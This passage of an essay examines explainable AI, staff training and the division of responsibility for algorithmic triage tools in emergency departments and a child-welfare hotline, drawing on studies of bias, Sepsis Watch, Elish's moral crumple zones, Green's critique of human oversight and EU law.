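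Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can insist on validation and still ask for explanations. They also think that the objection to explaining individual cases applies mostly to images. When software highlights part of a scan, a doctor can't tell what the model responded to there, but a glucose reading has a plain meaning, so she can consider whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. Triage models mostly use inputs of this kind, so the reply carries some weight here. Staff may still see a plausible reason for a wrong recommendation, though, because glucose may be a sensible reason even when the model assigns the patient the wrong triage level.

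Validation also has gaps. A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a patient whose pulse was mistyped. Hospitals can only validate a model on patients whose outcomes they know. The heart models that Schubert and colleagues built did well on patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test but worse than guessing on the rest, so a hospital that checked them only on tested patients would have approved them. Cinà and colleagues add that clinical trials often fail to reflect ordinary practice and quickly go out of date. They think explanations are useful before a trial starts, when developers can use them to find and discard models that rely on clinically implausible inputs.

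Staff may also ignore a tool that is accurate but gives no reasons. Hildt describes a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it identified more cardiac arrests than dispatchers had, and sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them. Nobody has studied why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts. Hildt suggests that the lack of reasons may have played an essential part, but she also mentions poor training and the number of false alarms.

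### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that post-hoc explanations are a mistake but concludes instead that designers should build models people can read directly. Such a triage model might give 3 points for oxygen saturation below 93 per cent, 2 for a respiratory rate above 24 and 1 for age over 75, and propose level 2 for anyone with 4 points or more. A nurse can see the whole calculation, which is also the explanation, so the explanation can't be wrong about how the model reached its proposal.

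*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Rudin also proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. The hospital or its supplier would have to provide this proof, and few black boxes are likely to meet the requirement, according to the article.

One objection is that readable models may be less accurate. Cinà and colleagues accept that some are, and would decide case by case whether the loss is acceptable. They recommend a simple model wherever possible, and cite one for predicting strokes that was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score and as accurate as the best machine-learning methods. That result may not hold for triage, but a hospital could check by fitting both kinds of model to data from its own past patients, which is roughly what Rudin's rule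 would require.

A harder objection for Rudin is that people who can read a model may still be unable to check its recommendations. Fok and Weld note that the weights of a large linear model are perfectly faithful, but nobody could use them to verify an answer. They report that studies comparing readable models with post-hoc explanations found no significant difference in how well people decided.

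Staff can also follow a readable model uncritically. On the points scale above, a 60-year-old man who fainted this morning and is breathing 26 times a minute scores 2. The nurse can redo the sum, find it correct and leave him at level 3, although the scale gives no points for fainting. Checking the arithmetic may even make her more confident in the result. It is easier to notice that fainting is missing from a short scale than from a black box that lists its top reasons, but she still has to think to look for it.

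### A stigmatising detail in the record

Rudin's remedy is of little use for large language models, which nobody can read in this way. But these models can produce fluent reasons for a triage decision, which Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) consider an advantage in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. A test published in October 2026 shows how such a model can make an error whose cause might never appear in the reasons it gives.

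UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study in which Jarrett and colleagues used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source language models which patient to put first. With neutral records, all three models picked the higher-risk patient well over half the time. The researchers then added details to the records, such as frequent emergency visits or a psychiatric history, and asked again.

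Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. In up to 9.4 per cent of comparisons, describing the patient as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from the one who later deteriorated. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 per cent. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. The results varied widely between models, and choosing between two patients is simpler than ordering a full waiting room.

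Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from differences in the facts described, since the paired phrases did not always mean the same thing. One pair was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin today is in a different medical situation from one on stable treatment, although it is hard to see why that would justify a longer wait.

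These figures show only which patient a model put first, and its stated reasons might not have revealed why. A model that moved a patient down because of her frequent visits might cite her stable vital signs and mild pain. Both reasons would be true, but they would be just as true if the record left out the visits. A nurse sees only one version of the record and would notice nothing wrong.

If the model did cite the patient's frequent visits, an alert nurse might object. But UT Southwestern notes that human staff also tend to downgrade patients they think of as "frequent flyers", and a nurse with that habit would find the reason sensible. She also couldn't tell whether the visits had changed the decision, because in at least nine comparisons in ten, even the most harmful details didn't make the model switch away from the patient who later deteriorated.

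The researchers found the effect by describing the same patient to a model with and without the detail. Staff have no time to do that during triage, but a hospital could run the same test before adopting a tool. Software could also search records for stigmatising wording first. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a language model trained for this task classified intensive care notes with 97.2 per cent accuracy. Such a search would find the wording but would not show whether it influenced a triage decision.

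Tests on altered or partial records have exposed other weaknesses of language models. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) evaluated models at five points in the conversation between nurse and patient, and found that information given after the patient's main complaint did not improve the models' triage. A rationale that cited this later information would suggest that it had helped. Asking for reasons can also change the decisions. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a model compared patients more consistently when it also had to give a brief explanation, though consistent comparisons can still be wrong.

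Sometimes the text does expose the error. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, on 60 patient scenarios, and its advice was not urgent enough in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the tool often reassured users even when it had identified dangerous symptoms. A triage nurse who read the symptoms and the advice together could see that they conflicted. But if a model put a frequent visitor second and gave the patient's stable vital signs as the reason, the nurse would have no such contradiction to notice.

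## The case for teaching staff how the tool works

If a hospital found that its triage model moved frequent visitors down the queue, it could tell nurses before they first used the model. This would be a tool-level explanation, which describes the model as a whole rather than the reasons for one score. Such an explanation covers the model's inputs, what it predicts, how often it is wrong and for which patients, and which situations it can't assess.

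The reasons for putting this kind of information first are partly practical. A nurse can learn it away from the triage desk, so patients don't wait longer while she does. It also helps her with patients the model ranks low or doesn't flag, since she may never see an explanation of those results.

### What staff would need to know

Staff who know which inputs a triage model uses can tell what relevant information it lacks. In the earlier example, a nurse couldn't tell whether a proposed level 3 already reflected a patient's fainting. If she knows that the model uses only age, vital signs and recorded illnesses, she can work this out for him and for every later patient.

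Call workers at the Allegheny County hotline sometimes know things that the tool's data leaves out. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a child's father. The worker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller was worried about a visiting relative who did not appear in the tool's data, so staff chose to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the county introduced the tool for calls that leave the risk unclear. The score summarizes hundreds of items of administrative data that workers struggle to use systematically, while the worker knows what the caller said.

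Staff also need error rates for different groups, because an overall rate can hide a weakness in one of them. In the example of 100 arrivals, the model flagged 8 of the 10 patients who would deteriorate. Suppose 4 of those 10 had no medical history on file, and the model flagged only 2 of them. Its sensitivity is then 80 per cent overall, but 50 per cent for patients without a history and 100 per cent for the rest. A nurse who knew only the overall figure would be equally reassured by the absence of a flag in either group.

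### Predicted risk and the benefit of being seen

Which outcome the tool predicts may be the most important thing to teach staff, because they can easily mistake a ranking by risk for a ranking by who would gain most from attention. Suppose one doctor is free and two patients are waiting. Patient A has an advanced cancer that treatment can barely slow, and patient B has a severe infection that antibiotics can cure.

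| | Risk of death if he waits | Risk of death if seen now | Benefit of being seen now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Patient B | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

A model that predicts death ranks patient A first, although patient B would gain five times as much from prompt care. The model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of death given the patient's data. The doctor's choice depends on how much waiting would raise that probability, which is P(Y | X, waits) − P(Y | X, seen now). Ranking by risk works well when the patients at greatest risk also gain most from prompt care. That may often be true in an emergency department, but it isn't true of high-risk patients whom prompt care can hardly help.

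Past treatment distorts the ranking further. If hospitals had always treated patients like B at once, their records would show a death rate of 5 per cent, and the model would rank him even lower. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, cite a real example described by a team at Microsoft Research. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had sent them to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Doctors who used the model to decide whom to treat at home could have withheld that care.

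Sendak and colleagues remembered this case when somebody asked whether a model at their own institution, Duke University, could help choose patients for intensive care. The model predicted at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, and its designers wanted it to prompt early discussions about palliative care and the goals of treatment. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, which evaluates a model of this kind, includes a fact sheet that rules out using it to choose patients for intensive care, because treatment during the stay may lower the risk the model predicts.

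The Allegheny score has a similar gap. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), it estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Call workers mainly want to know whether the child is safe now. The designers hoped the longer-term prediction would complement this focus, but Kawakami and colleagues found that workers were unsure how to combine the two. One supervisor described truant teenagers of 15 or 16 who got high scores because the tool drew on records from several programmes. The supervisor did not think truancy put them at high risk.

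One call worker pointed out that only the agency can remove children, so its involvement raises the risk of removal. If an investigation can make removal more likely, even a perfect forecast of removal wouldn't show which families an investigation would help.

Teaching can make staff aware of this gap but can't close it. Hospital records show how a patient fared after either waiting or seeing a doctor promptly, but not how the same patient would have fared otherwise. Someone still has to judge how much seeing a doctor promptly would help.

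### What hotline workers worked out for themselves

Staff who learn little about a tool from their employer form their own theories. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Most of them knew very little about how the tool worked, although many had used it for years. Several remembered basic training in how to run it and view the score, but few recalled being told which inputs it used or how much each one counted. The county published documentation online but deliberately told its workers little, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

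The workers experimented instead. They made informal bets on a score before running the tool and discussed surprising results across the open office. Some ran the tool with and without a family member included to see how much that person's records affected the score.

Their theories were partly right. They correctly thought that repeated reports and younger children raised the score. They also thought that every extra person on a report raised it, but while more parents or alleged perpetrators did, more children lowered it. Some believed that the type of allegation had little or no effect, although the tool had used broad categories of allegation since 2018. One worker told the researchers that allegations made no difference, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score rise.

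These theories influenced decisions. Workers guessed why a score was high and then considered whether that was a good reason, in effect inventing the case-level explanations that the tool didn't provide. A worker who thought a large family had inflated a score could lower the score even though the number of children had already reduced it.

Keeping the tool's workings secret didn't stop workers from adjusting their entries. One worker who believed that allegations affected the score avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if they seemed likely to raise it unfairly. Others lost confidence in the tool. A supervisor saw one score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and a call screener compared using the tool to religious faith.

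Several workers in Kawakami and colleagues' study said they would make better use of the score if they understood it. That is plausible, but the study covered 13 people at one agency and had no better-informed group for comparison. *Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare*, a study of two county agencies, also reports that internal communication and the way an agency introduced its tool affected how useful staff thought it was.

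### A label for the model

The simplest remedy is a fact sheet. Sendak and colleagues designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, based on the information that comes with food and drugs. Their example covers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. It gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, how the model calculates the score, its performance, directions for use, and warnings. The warnings are against using the model in settings where nobody has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care units without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically.

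A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere would need a new label, with figures for its own patients. The label would also include a version number, so that staff could see what had changed.

Nurses need figures that show how likely a flagged patient is to deteriorate. Developers commonly report the AUC, which measures how often a model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it. Sendak and colleagues argue that the AUC gives a clinician who has just received an alert no guidance, partly because it ignores how common the outcome is. In the example of 100 arrivals, 40 per cent of flagged patients deteriorate. If only 1 arrival in 100 deteriorated and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, that figure would fall to about 6 per cent, while the AUC might not change.

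Sendak and colleagues say their label still needs rigorous testing. They point to "drug facts" boxes, which researchers have evaluated in several randomised trials, as an instructive example of communicating risk. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that Duke's innovation institute now produces such sheets for its machine-learning projects. However, a busy nurse may never open one. Participants interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted the information inside the software, where they could consult it at any time. They also wanted e-learning and practice sessions to help them remember it.

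### Practice cases and feedback

A nurse may read on a model's label that it often misses patients with no medical history, but not think of this when such a patient arrives. Practice cases might make the error more familiar. A trainer could show nurses ten past patients with the triage levels the model proposed, three of which were wrong because the patient's record was empty. After the nurses had chosen a level for each patient, the trainer would reveal what happened to that patient. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice, though it doesn't test them.

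Trainers would then have to check that nurses had learned the right skill. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), a paper on language models, proposes measuring whether people can predict when a model will err, because people often find this difficult. In the Allegheny County betting games, workers instead became fairly good at predicting the score, but the games gave them no information about whether it was right.

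An experiment on cancer diagnosis offers some indirect support for practising with an AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared participants who had help from a predictive AI during training, during the later diagnostic task, during both or not at all. Those who never had it were right 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 71.0 per cent for those who had it only in training. The training-only group also identified 74.7 per cent of the positive cases, compared with 70.6 per cent for those who had the AI only during the task. So people can keep some of what they learn from practising with an AI after they lose access to it. But this experiment measured improvement in diagnosis, and recognising an AI's mistakes may be harder to learn.

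Feedback on past decisions would continue staff training on the job. In 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services planned to create an onboarding module on the science behind its tool and to give call workers feedback on when their overrides improve or weaken performance. The county sees the results of an investigation only for calls it investigates, a problem known as selective labels. It can therefore more easily show a worker the result when she investigates a low-scoring call than when she decides not to investigate a high-scoring one.

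### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

A hospital can also train a small group thoroughly and have them interpret the tool for everyone else. Duke University Hospital did this with Sepsis Watch, which it launched in its emergency department in November 2018. The tool predicts whether a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours, but doesn't explain its predictions. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinical leaders accepted this in exchange for better performance. They thought explanations mattered less because sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them.

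A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the whole emergency department on a tablet, usually without seeing the patients. The tablet shows a card for each patient, which is black if the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk. For a black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete the recommended tests and treatment. Before the launch, about 14 patients met the criteria on an average day and another 7 were at high risk.

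These nurses trained in person. They reviewed how to diagnose and treat sepsis, practised on a test version of the tool filled with invented data, and discussed who was responsible for what. The hospital also produced a one-page handout. Emergency physicians learned about the tool at faculty meetings and by email. Both groups saw how accurate the model was overall, along with individual cases in which it could have detected sepsis hours before the diagnosis. Such cases encourage staff to trust the tool but don't prepare them for its errors.

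Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven physicians a few months after the launch. The nurses praised the tool's accuracy, while the physicians were more sceptical and complained of missed cases and false alarms. Training may not explain this difference, since the nurses were the tool's main users and received data on its success, and three of the eight had helped to develop the programme.

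Even the trained nurses felt unable to judge whether the model was valid. Physicians sometimes asked them why a patient who didn't look septic was at high risk, and the nurses couldn't explain. Some nurses waited for more information to appear in the record before they phoned, which lost some of the time the early warning had given them. One nurse thought physicians dismissed alerts about stable patients because they hadn't understood that the tool predicts sepsis before a patient becomes unstable. Clearer teaching about what the tool predicts might have prevented that misunderstanding.

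A physician told the interviewers that calls from Sepsis Watch seemed to come an hour after every order for blood cultures. This pattern is plausible because the model updates its predictions hourly, and its inputs include steps that doctors take when they suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics. An alert may therefore partly reflect the physician's own suspicion of sepsis, in which case she shouldn't treat it as an independent second opinion. A trainer could explain this in a sentence, and it would help her interpret many later alerts.

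The arrangement depends heavily on the nurses. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the nurses managed professional hierarchies to make the tool work, and argue that this labour is often hidden and undervalued. Nurses may also control what physicians hear. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* evaluates a different sepsis system, in which nurses receive the alerts and decide which to pass on. Physicians heard about roughly 55 per cent of them. If a nurse misunderstands such a tool and holds back a correct alert, the physician may never find out.

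### Where general knowledge falls short

A nurse can understand a tool well and still miss its error in a particular case. In the example of 100 arrivals, both missed patients had no medical history on file. Suppose 30 of the 80 unflagged patients, including those two, had none. A nurse who knows that the tool is weaker without a history can concentrate on those 30, whose risk is 6.7 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent across all 80. But she still can't tell which two are in danger, and reassessing all 30 would take 42 minutes at 1.41 minutes each.

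Knowing how the tool works also wouldn't help staff notice that someone had typed a respiratory rate of 36 instead of 16, but a reason shown on the screen might. The hotline workers wanted both kinds of explanation. They wanted to learn about the tool in general, but one call screener also wanted to see the three main influences on each score, and several wanted to change the inputs and see the result. General knowledge would also help staff interpret the reasons on the screen, such as "age" in TriageGO.

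Knowing correctly how the model works can also lead staff to overcorrect. Hotline workers knew that repeated reports raise the score, and they often discounted high scores when separated parents kept reporting each other. Discounting makes sense if the call itself suggests such a dispute. But the designers fitted the model to past reports, which presumably included many such disputes, so the weight on repeated reports already allows for them on average. A worker who marks down every family with many earlier reports corrects for these disputes twice.

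Staff also forget their training, as the Allegheny workers' vague memories of theirs suggest. At least four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without the tool, so they would have missed any course given only at its launch. Hospitals can repeat courses and test what staff remember. In *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, nurses who responded to electronic sepsis alerts took a two-week course and had to score at least 85 per cent on a written test. Their alert follows fixed rules, though, so its workings are much easier to teach than a machine-learning model's.

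When a tool is updated, what staff learned in training can become wrong, even if they remember it well. Allegheny County stopped using public welfare records in its score in November 2018, but workers interviewed later still thought that a family's use of public assistance raised the score. They could not reliably detect the change from the scores alone, so the county needed to tell them.

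## The case for holding the organisation responsible

The Allegheny County call workers could hardly have discovered on their own that the county had dropped public welfare records from its score. But if one of them misread a score because she didn't know this, and set aside a call about a child in danger, the decision would be hers. Supporters of holding the organisation responsible point out that the county chose the tool, set the threshold, planned the training and decided how many workers to put on a shift. They think the county should be responsible for the outcome unless the worker had a realistic chance of changing it.

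### Time, information and authority

To correct a wrong recommendation, a worker needs time to examine the case, information that reveals the mistake and authority to act on it. The chance that she corrects it is the product of three probabilities:

P(corrects) = P(examines) × P(notices | examines) × P(changes | notices)

Suppose a nurse has time to properly examine half of the patients a model gets wrong. She notices the mistake in 40 per cent of those, and the hospital's rules let her correct half of the mistakes she notices. She then corrects 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, of the model's mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 arrivals, she would correct one or two of the model's 14 mistakes, even though the hospital could truthfully say that a nurse has the final say on every patient.

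These figures are invented, but they show why training alone may achieve little. If training doubled the share of mistakes the nurse notices, she would still correct only 20 per cent.

The hospital controls most of this. Its staffing largely determines how long the nurse has with each patient, its records and software determine what she can see, and its rules, such as the one-level limit at most hospitals with TriageGO, determine what she may change. She mainly controls how carefully she looks in the time she has.

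### Elish's moral crumple zone

Blame may still fall on the nurse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in her position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots without the usual protection against a stall. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

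The French investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training and the crew's responses, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus aircraft, so they had little practice for the emergency. Allegheny call workers who have never done the job without the tool are in a similar position.

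Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if people are bad at taking over in an emergency. Whatever goes wrong after the handover then looks like the pilot's error. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tested only the accuracy of a triage model and assumed that nurses would catch its errors.

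Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. By this reasoning, a triage nurse is more likely to be blamed when the model proposes too low a level for a patient in front of her than when it fails to flag someone she never sees, because people will say in hindsight that she should have noticed the first error.

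Elish chose these accidents as illustrations, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the disasters, but objects to accounts that consider only those actions.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can provide this oversight, but the evidence suggests that they can't. They also make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because officials can point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. Agency leaders and suppliers then escape responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause, and frontline staff take the blame.

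If Green is right, requiring human review can do more harm than good. Suppose a county board would reject a hotline tool that misses a fifth of the children in danger, but approves it because a worker will check every score. If the workers rarely catch the children the tool misses, their review adds almost no protection, yet because of it the board sees no reason to demand a better tool.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts the tool. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Workers could still override the tool, but the agency could not assume that they would use this power well.

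The proposal depends on Green's claim that people oversee algorithms badly, which researchers can test by measuring how often staff correct wrong scores. The results may differ between a judge with a file and a nurse with a patient in front of her. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him describing overseers who have "a tight schedule" and many cases to review, as staff at most triage desks do. Green's remedy also fits public agencies better than private hospitals, which have no electorate to consult. The first agency to use a tool will have no evidence about its own staff until it runs a trial.

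### Why the worker should still answer

The opposing view is that the person who makes the decision must remain responsible for it, because she can see things that neither the model nor the organisation can. A nurse notices that a patient is grey and sweating before anyone has entered a measurement. The Allegheny worker who knew that a father was in jail could correct a score that rested on his records. A hospital's board can't observe these things, however well it chose the software. If the people who could have prevented a harm are responsible for it, the worker must share that responsibility.

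The people affected also need someone to answer to them. Suppose a man dies in a waiting room after his wife twice told the triage nurse he was getting worse. A letter from the hospital about thresholds and sensitivity would not explain why nobody came. The nurse can describe what she saw and how she interpreted it, and the wife can question her. Elish herself grants that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society can't hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice.

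Spreading responsibility across an organisation may leave nobody with enough of it to act. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this the problem of many hands. The programmers relied on the hospital's tests, the hospital relied on the supplier's figures, and everyone relied on the nurse. Under a rule that the nurse answers for the patients she triages, the family at least knows whom to hold responsible.

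Removing the nurse's responsibility could also make her less careful. If "the software proposed level 4" is always a sufficient excuse, she can be blamed only when she overrides the model. She would then have a reason to follow it even when the patient is grey and sweating. She might also lose the authority to override the model, since employers seldom let staff decide matters they don't have to answer for.

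Supporters of this view can point to aviation, where US federal rules have long made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. Elish criticises the courts for upholding this rule while automation took over much of the control, but she notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer. The rule evidently didn't prevent that improvement, though nothing in the record shows that it helped.

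These arguments are reasons not to excuse the worker altogether, but neither Elish nor Green proposes that. They don't justify blaming a nurse for a patient she had no time to see. The claim that blame encourages care is also uncertain, because fear of blame can make a nurse follow the model as easily as it can make her check its recommendation. Her response depends on whether her managers and the public would judge her more harshly for a mistaken override than for following a mistaken recommendation.

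### Dividing responsibility by control

A shared-responsibility view avoids choosing between the worker and the organisation. Each party answers for what it controlled and could reasonably have done differently.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Training data, predicted outcome, testing, screen design, instructions | Weaknesses it knew of, or should have found, and did not disclose |
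| Organisation | Choice of tool, threshold, staffing, training, override rules, monitoring | Using the tool where it doesn't work, or giving staff no real chance to correct it |
| Supervisor | Approval of overrides, allocation of work during a shift | Refusing a well-founded override, or ignoring a warning that staff can't keep up |
| Worker | Her own examination, the data she enters, the decision within her authority | Ignoring clear evidence that she had the time and authority to act on |

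In the earlier example, the patient is visibly short of breath but has no flag. If the nurse saw him struggling and could have moved him up, she must explain why she didn't. If the hospital had told her to examine only flagged patients, the hospital must explain that rule. If she asked to move him and her supervisor refused, the supervisor must explain the refusal. If the supplier knew that the model often misses patients without a medical history but left this out of its instructions, the supplier must answer for the omission.

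Several of these can be true at once. One party's failure doesn't cancel another's, so holding the hospital more responsible need not make the nurse less responsible.

It can be hard to establish afterwards how much control each party had. Each has an incentive to play down its own control, and the nurse usually has the fewest documents to support her account. An organisation can reduce this problem by writing down in advance who sets the threshold, who checks for missed cases and who may approve an override. It can also record how many patients were waiting when the nurse made the decision, which would show whether she had time to do better.

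### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, divides duties in roughly this way between suppliers and organisations, which it calls providers and deployers. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

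Other triage models may fall outside this entry. Police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime come under a separate law enforcement heading. No entry names child-protection hotlines. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, and the European Commission gives the example of a tool that identifies people who need preventive care. Such a tool is outside that entry only if nobody uses its output to prioritise or otherwise influence access to the service. An investigation that a family does not want is hardly a service in this sense, so it is unclear whether the entry covers a hotline tool.

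Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it in any particular case, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name. A supplier could build some of the oversight measures into the software and leave others, such as a second check on certain patients, to the hospital.

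Article 26 requires the organisation to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

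This partly meets Green's criticism, because a hospital can't comply just by telling a nurse that she has the final say. But Article 26 does not mention time. A court or regulator could read "support" to include enough staff, or could accept a training course and a telephone helpline as sufficient. The two Articles also do not require a hospital to show, before it starts using the model, that its nurses catch the model's mistakes, which is the evidence Green wants.

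### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI, as amended | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 86, on explanations to people affected | 2 August 2026 |
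| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other older systems have no final deadline. A supplier that has lawfully sold a triage model before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old model for years, while a public hospital with the same model has until August 2030 to comply. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to put off redesigning a model, even when a redesign would make it safer.

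The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some requirements for AI in regulated products, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions apply, for example where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice limited how far an organisation can avoid this rule by having a person approve each decision.

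SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

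The Court's reasoning matters for triage because it depends on how much the score actually influences decisions, as well as on who signs the form. If a hotline's workers followed a low score in 99 of 100 calls without considering anything else, the county would find it hard to call the score mere advice. That description would be more accurate if workers often departed from the score because of what callers told them. The Court did not set a percentage, and frequent agreement alone might only mean that workers and model were both usually right.

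The ruling does not apply straightforwardly to a hospital. SCHUFA produced the score and a separate lender used it, whereas a hospital may run the triage model itself and have a nurse examine each patient. The case also concerned data protection, so it doesn't settle who is liable when a patient is harmed.

Wisconsin took a different approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Green discusses. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. The supplier kept its formula secret, as SCHUFA had done. The state's Supreme Court let the sentence stand, partly because Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate his score.

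The Wisconsin court trusted judges to limit the score's influence. Judges may consider the score but not treat it as decisive, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry a warning about its limitations, including the secrecy of the formula. A sentencing judge has far more time than a triage nurse, but Green's criticism still applies. The warning calls for caution but doesn't specify how much weight the score deserves, and a judge who has already seen the score may not know how far it influenced her other reasons.

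### What staff and the people affected are each owed

A nurse needs an explanation before she decides whether to follow the recommendation, while a patient usually wants one afterwards, to understand what happened and perhaps to challenge it. European law treats these two kinds of explanation separately.

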